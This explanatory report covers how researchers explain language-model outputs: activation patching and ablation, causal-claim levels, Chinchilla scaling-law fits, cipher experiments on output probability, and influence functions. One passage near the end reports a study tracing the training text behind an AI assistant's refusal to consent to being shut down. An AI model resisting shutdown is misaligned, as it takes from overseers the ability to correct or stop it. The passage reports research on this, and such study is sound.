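# Explaining the behaviour of large language models: general causal-statistical accounts and traces of single outputs

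## What it means to explain a language model's output

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Software picks one piece according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, then runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Engineers choose the model's architecture and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Nobody writes the rules that produce the probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

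No design document explains why a model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers can explain the output by citing general causes, such as the training text and the size of the model, that make outputs of this sort likely, or by tracing the computation of this one output through the model's components. The two kinds of explanation need different evidence, and knowing what the computation consists of helps to show why.

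### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments or characters that the model reads or writes as single units. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This gives one vector for each token position, and a series of layers then adds to these vectors. The numbers in the table and the layers are the weights, which are fixed by training and are the same for every prompt. The numbers that the model computes for a particular prompt are activations.

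Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At the position of "is", the head computes a query vector *q* and compares it with a key vector *k* from every position up to that point. It turns the matches into shares *a* that add up to one, then sums the value vectors *v* from those positions in proportion to their shares. For position *i*, this sum is Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ grows with the product *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ. The head multiplies the sum by another set of weights and adds the result to the vector at "is". A head can thus carry information about "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

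An MLP neuron works within one position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, applies a function that roughly preserves large positive values and suppresses the rest, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result.

After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, which may have a hundred thousand entries or more. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

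*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. At *T* = 1, a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable, since e³ ≈ 20. A sampling step then either draws one token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one.

Sampling happens outside the network. When it is random, the same prompt can produce "Austin" on one run and something else on the next, even though the activations behind that token are identical. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates the model, which returns a probability distribution, from the system, which adds the sampler and any surrounding tools. An explanation of the model accounts for the probability of "Austin". If the word that appeared had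 only a 3% chance, explaining why it appeared also requires the sampler's random draw.

### A complete record of the arithmetic

A language model computes its output entirely by arithmetic, which anyone with the weights can log. Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, with 64 attention heads and 28,672 MLP neurons in each layer. Processing one token uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 140 billion operations. Comparisons between positions add only about 26 million for a ten-token prompt. The vector at "is" depends on all the earlier positions, so a full record of how the model produced "Austin" covers all ten, or roughly 1.4 trillion operations. A person checking one per second would need about 44,000 years. A more practical log keeps only the activations, including about 2.3 million neuron values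 per position, and fits on a laptop.

Language models are odd objects of scientific study because researchers can observe them exactly and still not understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene on any number at any point. In practice, this requires access to the weights, which companies withhold for many of the strongest models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full trace of a computation its "straightforward explanation". This trace exists for every input and amounts to a formal proof that the network *f* maps the input *x* to the output *y*, but it is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

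Most of the 1.4 trillion operations in the log could probably have come out slightly differently and left "Austin" as the top prediction, but the log doesn't mark the ones that could not. It also gives no meaning for any of the numbers, and it covers only one prompt, so changing "Dallas" to "Chicago" would require a new log. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. On their account, understanding some observations means having a shorter description from which one could reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that brevity is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

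An explanation can also be too brief. "It is only predicting the next token" and "it is only multiplying matrices" are true of every language model output, so neither explains why a model produced "Austin" rather than "Houston". Millière and Buckner (2024) call this mistake the Re-description Fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They make the same objection to a complete mathematical description of the network as a single function, which on its own would not explain the network's behaviour in any specific context.

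### Two kinds of explanation

Philosophers of science were debating what an explanation must add to a description long before language models existed. The most influential modern starting point is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which explaining an event means deriving it from laws and prior conditions. A transformer's log comes close to meeting that standard, which is perhaps a reason to doubt the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists two proposals by the American philosopher Wesley Salmon among the attempts to find an alternative.

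Salmon's earlier proposal, from 1971, was statistical relevance. A factor X is relevant to an outcome Y if it changes the probability of Y, so that P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y). Among prompts that ask for a state capital, for example, the presence of "Dallas" raises the probability of the completion "Austin", so it is relevant. Counting completions for prompts with and without a trailing space would show whether the space is relevant too.

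But many factors change the probability of an event without causing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the standard example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise together because hot weather brings people to the beach. Similarly, newer language models tend to be larger and trained on more text, so a model's age, size and amount of training text will all be statistically relevant to whether it correctly answers "Austin", even if one of them has no effect on the answer. Salmon later adopted a causal-mechanical view, on which an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that led to the event.

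Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on the later Salmon in defining mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks. An explanation belongs to the field if it meets four conditions:

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the network and not the system around it.
- It is *ontic*: the things it mentions really exist in the network and are not just useful fictions.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect and leaves no unexplained gap.
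- It is *falsifiable*: some experiment could show it to be wrong.

An explanation of one output that aims at this standard is a pathway trace. It identifies the components that were active in producing the output and their effects on one another. For "Austin" it might run as follows. Attention heads carry information from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. There, activations that respond to Texas combine with activations that respond to requests for a capital, and together they raise the logit of "Austin" above its rivals. (Researchers at Anthropic have published a trace of roughly this shape.)

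For lack of an established term, this report uses "causal-statistical account" to mean an explanation of a kind of output by general causes that make it more or less probable. A causal-statistical account of "Austin" would start from training, without referring to internal components such as attention heads. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the token that comes next. The training text mentions Dallas, Texas and Austin together very often, and a large enough model retains such associations and can combine them. Models trained this way on such text therefore tend to answer "Austin" and to do worse on the capitals of places that people seldom write about.

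The two accounts are compatible. Training shaped the weights, which, given the prompt, produced the activations and the logits. A causal-statistical account covers the early part of that chain and a trace covers the end, so one can be right while the other is wrong. If a model had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", with no intermediate step through Texas, the trace above would be false, but the account from training could remain almost unchanged.

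That example also shows why correctly predicting the output is a weak test of a trace, since the one-step and two-step stories both end in "Austin". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Only explanatory faithfulness would distinguish the two stories. They concede that how close the match should be depends partly on purpose, since someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

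### Testing by intervention

Researchers can look for evidence of the Texas step with a probe, a small separate classifier that they train to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. If a probe can tell prompts about Texan cities from others, the activations contain information about the state, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word in any meaningful sense.

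The recommended test for direct causation is the one associated with the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. The test distinguishes cause from effect, because forcing Y to change does not change X. It also works at any scale, since one can intervene on the prompt, an activation or the training text.

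For causal-statistical accounts, the relevant intervention is usually a change to training. For example, researchers could train two sets of models that differ only in whether their training text ever mentions the capital of Texas, and compare how often each set produces "Austin". This is very expensive at the size of current commercial models, so researchers often compare existing models instead, which brings back the problem of factors that change together.

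Inside a trained network interventions are cheap, and two are standard. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see what changes. The choice between zero and the average can affect the result. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in ordinary use, in which case part of the damage comes from feeding the later layers something strange. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it takes on another prompt:

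1. Run the Dallas prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Dallas", for which the right answer is "Springfield", and store those activations too.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the Chicago run.
4. Compare the logits of "Austin" and "Springfield" with those from the first run.

If the patch cuts the lead of "Austin" from 6 logits to 1, the overwritten activation carried much of what distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, placing an activation from the Dallas run into the Chicago run to test whether it alone is enough to make "Austin" the top answer. Both tests are useful because a component can be enough to produce an answer without being needed for it.

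Failure to find an effect is harder to interpret. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same result. If a model has both the route through Texas and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, it will still answer "Austin" when either one is ablated. Ablating them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though together they account for the whole answer. Testing components in combination would catch this, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

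### One case and many

A claim about one case concerns a single output from one run of a model on one prompt, while a claim about a population concerns a frequency or an average over some set. A population claim means little unless we specify the set. The set could be a thousand prompts about capitals given to one model, a thousand outputs sampled from one prompt, or fifty model instances, each a trained model with its own architecture, starting weights and training data.

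Neither sort of claim yields the other. Suppose that ablating a certain head lowers a model's score on questions about capitals from 90% to 60%. The head matters on average, and it may still have contributed nothing on the Dallas prompt. An average of zero is no safer, because a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half will show no net effect. In the other direction, a perfect trace of "Austin" is evidence about one prompt. To extend it to Chicago, let alone to a different model, takes either more experiments or an argument that nothing relevant has changed. (For a different model there is the added question of what would count as the same circuit, that is, the same set of connected components producing the behaviour.)

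A causal-statistical account is by construction a claim about a population of cases, whereas a pathway trace begins as a claim about one case. Much of the confusion over whether interpretability findings "generalise" comes from mistaking one kind of claim for the other.

### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a way of keeping track. They borrow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished claims of association, intervention and counterfactual, and they hold that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. Applied to the running example, the levels look like this:

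| Level | A question about "Austin" | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with the answer "Austin"? | Ordinary runs on many prompts, with no interference | Whether the model uses those activations |
| Intervention | Does overwriting an activation change how probable "Austin" is, on average over a set of prompts? | Ablation or patching on those prompts | Whether other components could do the same job, and whether the effect holds on new prompts |
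| Counterfactual | On this run, which gave "Austin", would the output have been "Springfield" if the activation had taken its Chicago value? | The observed run, the intervention, and a causal model that fixes what else stays the same | Other prompts, and general statements such as "this layer stores the state" |

Under this scheme, claims often go beyond the evidence. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that around half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. A typical case is a patching experiment whose results are described as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The experiment shows that a set of components can shift the output, but not that it is the only set that can, as "the" implies. The figure is uncertain because language models did the annotation under human oversight, the papers were not a random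 sample, and the count depends on how strongly one reads verbs like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues therefore call the gaps potential and attribute them more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

The counterfactual level matters most for explaining a single output, and it is also where their position is most open to dispute. They describe a counterfactual as a three-step inference. One infers the background factors from the observed run, then changes the variable of interest, then computes the new outcome with the background factors held fixed. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if layer 5 had taken the value it takes for the Colosseum. They say ordinary patching performs only the middle step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

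This caution is clearly right for a patient who recovered after taking a drug, because nobody can replay the case without the drug and the background factors are largely hidden. But a transformer can be rerun with the same weights and prompt while layer 5 is overwritten. The rest of the network then computes what the output would have been, with no hidden factor left to infer. For statements about raw activations, the gap between the second and third levels therefore looks smaller than Joshi and colleagues suggest, and they themselves list it as an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers.

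Their caution applies again once the statement is about Texas. The condition "if the model had not been thinking of Texas" does not describe one definite change to the numbers, as "if this activation had taken its Chicago value" does. The Chicago and Dallas values may differ in the information they carry about region, population or climate as well as state, and a patch swaps all of it at once. To say that Texas made the difference, a researcher needs some reason to believe that a particular part of the activation represents the state and nothing else. Rerunning the Dallas prompt cannot supply that reason, no matter how many times it is done.

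## Predicting behaviour from training: scaling laws and the cipher experiments

Researchers can predict a good deal about a language model without examining its activations. The most exact predictions of this kind come from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

### A formula for average error

The error here is the *loss*. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and its loss at that position is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The model's loss *L* is the average over many positions.

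Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model of it would often be unsure of the next token.
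- *N* is the number of weights, and *A*/*N*ᵅ is the penalty for having only that many. A transformer of limited size falls short of the ideal even after perfect training.
- *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the penalty for stopping there.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The exponents set how quickly the penalties shrink.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With α at 0.34, doubling the number of weights cuts the size penalty by about a fifth. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

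*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Since e^−1.94 is about 0.14, or one in seven, the next token is typically about as uncertain for such a model as a draw from seven equally likely options.

Hoffmann and colleagues built this model, called Chinchilla, as a test. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same amount of computation but had four times as many weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which is higher than its prediction for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. This was an intervention on training, because the researchers set *N* and *D* themselves.

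An older scaling law shows what can go wrong without such care. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in computation should be used to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the discrepancy partly to the earlier team using one fixed training length and schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. Developers had meanwhile trained several very large models on about 300 billion tokens each, in line with the older advice.

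### Similar predictions from different constants

The 2022 constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the data points they had recovered from the colours in a published plot. The original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values, as the original team later confirmed. The 2022 paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. Its stated margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

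The faulty constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, based on two other estimation methods that did not use the formula. The corrected constants also imply about 20, so the correction removed a contradiction in the original paper and left its main recommendation unchanged.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to 217 of the smaller runs, done to check fitting software. Each row below applies one set of constants to a model of Chinchilla's size and training length.

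| Constants | Ideal loss *E* | Size penalty | Data penalty | Total *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 2.02 |

The totals lie within 5% of each other, but the data penalty varies fourfold. Limited training text accounts for two-thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss with the 2022 constants, about half with the 2024 constants, and about a third with the 2026 constants. This variation has little effect on forecasts of the loss, but it changes the explanation of why the model falls short of the ideal.

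Forecasts also become less reliable when they extend far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget in each set. The most extreme curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted would be needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread came from poor fitting, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

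Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the average loss. Suppose a test text has a million tokens, one of which is the "Austin" that completes the Dallas prompt. If the model's probability for that token fell from 90% to 1%, *L* would rise by only 0.0000045. Two models can therefore have the same loss but answer the Dallas prompt differently. The formula has no term for any particular question, so predicting which kinds of answers will be wrong requires a different argument based on training.

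### A cipher by hand

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) take what they call a teleological approach. They work out what problem a system developed to solve, then ask what habits solving that problem would produce. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) The approach is modelled on biology. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of buried seeds, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food.

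Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. To decode "bjy", number the letters from 1 to 26 and count back 13, adding 26 whenever the result is below 1:

- *b* is 2, which becomes −11 and then 15, or *o*.
- *j* is 10, which becomes −3 and then 23, or *w*.
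- *y* is 25, which becomes 12, or *l*.

The answer is "owl". This procedure does not depend on whether "owl" is a likely word, and a shift of 2 would need the same steps with a smaller number. A person who had mastered the method should do about equally well on any shift and any message.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would be more accurate on rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, than on rot-2, which shifts each letter two places. Rot-13 appears in training text far more often, and neural networks generally do better at tasks they have seen more often. Accuracy should therefore depend on the *probability of the task*.

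The argument for the *probability of the output* uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The factor P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and its likelihood as text would not matter. With an imperfect grasp of the cipher, several candidates have a fit above zero. For example, if the message is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", a model might rate "owl" as fitting the code 19 times better than "own", but "own" as a thousand times more likely to be the last word. The odds would then favour "own" by about 53 to 1. These odds are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained for prediction should behave somewhat as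 if it multiplied such numbers, not that it literally does so.

The *probability of the input* should matter less than the probability of the output. A model may have seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit", and so handle it better, but this helps only when the task depends on experience with that particular input. Output probability can influence the answer whenever the model is unsure of it.

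### The 2023 experiments

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but the comparisons are still useful tests of the argument.

To test the effect of output probability, the team took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, keeping the sentences grammatical. Then they shuffled the middle words of the altered sentences to make a third set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The prompt named the cipher and gave an example. With random sampling switched off, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones.

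The test of task probability used the ordinary sentences with all 25 possible shifts. In C4, a large public collection of web text, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and below 3% on each of the other 22. It scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

The full study covered eleven tasks. The following GPT-4 results give an idea of the range:

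| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Result is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Result is improbable: 53% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Encode into rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Seldom mentioned: 23% |

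Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17% of the time when there were 29, a number people write less often.

As the argument predicted, input probability had a weaker and less regular effect than output probability. It strongly affected accuracy at giving people's birthdays, which no rule can derive from a name, but did not significantly affect GPT-4's accuracy at reversing words, encoding Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

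The argument also predicts which mistakes a model will make. McCoy and colleagues put single unlikely words in otherwise ordinary sentences, as in the owl example. Both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". On a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it sometimes returned famous quotations instead of the message, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

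Word frequency alone does not explain every error. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as the rarer word "decryption", the opposite of the error that frequency would predict. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the instructions, which were about ciphers, influenced the answer. The error would then still reflect sensitivity to the surrounding text.

### Is probability the cause?

One objection is that these results are correlations. Rare tasks may be harder for reasons other than their rarity, and shuffled sentences differ from ordinary ones in more than their probability.

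In the sentence experiments, the researchers at least intervened on the prompt, changing the message but not the model. They also ruled out some rival explanations. The replacement words had as many letters and tokens as the originals, and the coded messages in the three sets were about equally probable. Both models could spell nearly all of a thousand test words, so it is unlikely that they failed because they could not identify individual letters.

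Difficulty is a poor explanation of the results for different shifts, because a shift of 2 would have to be much harder than both 1 and 3. Rot-13 allows an even cleaner comparison, because encoding and decoding are the same operation in a 26-letter alphabet. GPT-4 nevertheless scored 51% on decoding and 21% on encoding.

In C4, "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Perhaps the most persuasive control is sorting numbers. The phrases "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common, so frequency should make almost no difference to accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. If sorting backwards were inherently hard for the model, its score on descending order should have been clearly lower.

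None of this evidence comes from intervening on training. C4 is also an imperfect stand-in for OpenAI's training text. Rot-13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The models were also trained to follow instructions in a second phase, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis on the grounds that it is much shorter. The direct test would be to train two models on text that differs only in whether rot-13 or rot-2 is the popular cipher. If the account is right, the model trained on the text where rot-2 is popular should be good at rot-2.

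Another reason for caution about the word "autoregression" is that any reader who decodes imperfectly and knows what English usually looks like will be inclined to write "own". The experiments support the claim that GPT-4 relied on such expectations. They are weaker evidence that this reliance came from predicting the next token in particular, since another way of learning from the same text might also have produced it.

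### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so o1 had been optimised for something besides predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

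Output probability still affected o1's performance on shift ciphers: it scored 92% in the most probable condition and 47% in the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 throughout, but the gap between the two conditions, in percentage points, was no smaller than GPT-4's.

Task frequency had less effect on o1, which did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tests, possibly because both were now too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the messages were less probable.

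Part of the effect also shifted from accuracy to the amount of reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but disclosed its length in tokens. On the acronym task, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens with second letters. Shift ciphers showed a similar difference between common and rare versions, while the other three tasks did not. For models that score near 100%, the number of reasoning tokens may be a better measure of the effect than accuracy.

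McCoy and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their approach, since o1 had been optimised both for reasoning and, presumably, for next-token prediction. That is fair, but it makes this test less risky than the first one. If the effect had vanished, one could have said that the training for reasoning had outweighed the training for prediction. A definite forecast about such a model would require a way to determine in advance how much each kind of training matters.

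Later work by other groups gives similar results, with complications. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models three worked examples of a cipher and asked them to infer the rule and decode a new message. The models often replaced words with synonyms, apparently guessing the rest of a message from the part they had decoded. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable messages, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 59% to 25% and that of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, from 24% to 6%. This test again changed the message while keeping the model fixed, but noise may make decoding harder for reasons other than reduced predictability.

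One result in the same study fits poorly with an explanation based on task frequency. A later version of o1 scored 60% on rot-13 and 79% on Atbash, which swaps *a* with *z*, *b* with *y* and so on. Rot-13 is probably more common online, although Li and colleagues did not measure this. The models also had to work out the rule from examples, which may be easier for Atbash.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method of generating better instructions for a model and finds larger gains on uncommon shifts than on common ones. It suggests that this is because the instructions spell out how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. If so, the model fails on some rare shifts because it doesn't apply a procedure that it can follow when told to. This is compatible with the original claim, which was only that rare tasks are harder for language models.

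The reasoning models named in these studies had all appeared by early 2025, so the studies don't show how much of the effect remains in the strongest models of late 2026.

### What kind of explanation this is

Ku and colleagues place the cipher results in a three-level scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying minds. The *computational* level covers the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The *implementation* level covers how physical parts, or here weights and activations, carry out those steps. For bird flight, the three levels are roughly aerodynamics, patterns of flapping and gliding, and muscles.

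The argument from next-token prediction belongs to the computational level, so it could yield surprising predictions about GPT-4 without access to its weights. It could also carry over in part to o1, because it relies on what the models' training had in common and does not assume that they share components.

Predicting behaviour from training also leaves open which algorithm the model uses. GPT-4 might have decoded rot-13 by shifting letters unreliably, or by recalling the coded forms of words it had seen. McCoy and colleagues suspect some memorisation, because GPT-4 encoded probable sentences better than improbable ones. Either method could produce the same broad sensitivity to probability, but their pathway traces would be very different.

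The account also cannot be used to predict individual outputs. GPT-4 failed on 49 of the 100 ordinary rot-13 sentences, and we cannot work out which 49 from the sentences' probability as a group. In the test with planted words, it changed "monument" to the likelier "moment" in one sentence but correctly kept "thanking" in another, although "thinking" was likelier.

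## Which training documents shaped one answer

The cipher experiments compare kinds of task. To connect training to a single answer, one can ask a narrower question: if one document had been missing from the training text, how would the probability of this answer have changed? Research on this question goes by the name of *training-data attribution*. (An attribution graph is something else, a diagram of how active features influenced one another on one prompt.)

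The direct way to test whether a document shaped an answer is to retrain the model without that document. But OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents, so testing each one would take 3.2 billion training runs. Most work in the field therefore tries to estimate what retraining would show.

### Influence functions

The statistician Frank Hampel described the best-known estimate in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. The method works out how the trained model would change if a document counted very slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to removing the document.

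Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimise the average loss over *N* documents. For a document *z*, add a term ε*L*(*z*, θ) to that average. With ε = 0 nothing changes, with ε = 1/*N* the training text gains a second copy of *z*, and with ε = −1/*N* the document disappears. Let *f* be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of "Austin". The influence of *z* on *f* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

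and the predicted change in *f* is ε × *I*(*z*).

- ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is the gradient of the document's loss, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Training on the document pushes the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse converts the push into a movement. Weights move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and hardly at all where the other documents hold them in place.
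- ∇*f*(θ) measures how the answer responds to each weight, and so converts the movement of the weights into a change in the answer.

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, trained on three "documents", the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 3. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The second derivative is 1, so *H*⁻¹ is also 1. We want to explain θ itself, so ∇*f* = 1, and the influence of the 6 is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε = −1/3, which gives a predicted change of −1. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

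The estimate is too small because deleting the 6 also removes a third of the curvature, but the formula leaves *H* unchanged. For a mean of *N* numbers, the true change is *N*/(*N* − 1) times the estimate, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

Language models also pose problems that more data does not solve. The formula assumes that training has reached a unique best setting of the weights, but developers usually stop before reaching an optimum, and many settings may fit the text equally well. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpreted the formula more modestly, as approximating what happens if one adjusts the finished model for or against a document, with a penalty for moving away from its current weights and outputs. This differs from what would have happened if the document had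 never been in the training data. They expect such estimates to miss events like the formation of complex circuits during training.

### Documents behind facts and reasoning

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest model's full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent, and considered only the MLP weights. They then scanned at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each, a fraction of the training data.

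One test looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects like Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For a word problem about selling clips, a top passage for the smallest model was about a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator, while one for the largest was a calculation of the average number of friends per girl.

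More surprisingly, a passage had significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero.

The influence was also spread widely. A score of 1 means that a second copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by *e*, or about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight answers from the largest model. No passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together. If so, there is often no single document responsible for an answer. Thousands of web pages presumably mention that Austin is the capital of Texas, and deleting any one of them would change almost nothing, as with removing one of several redundant routes inside a model.

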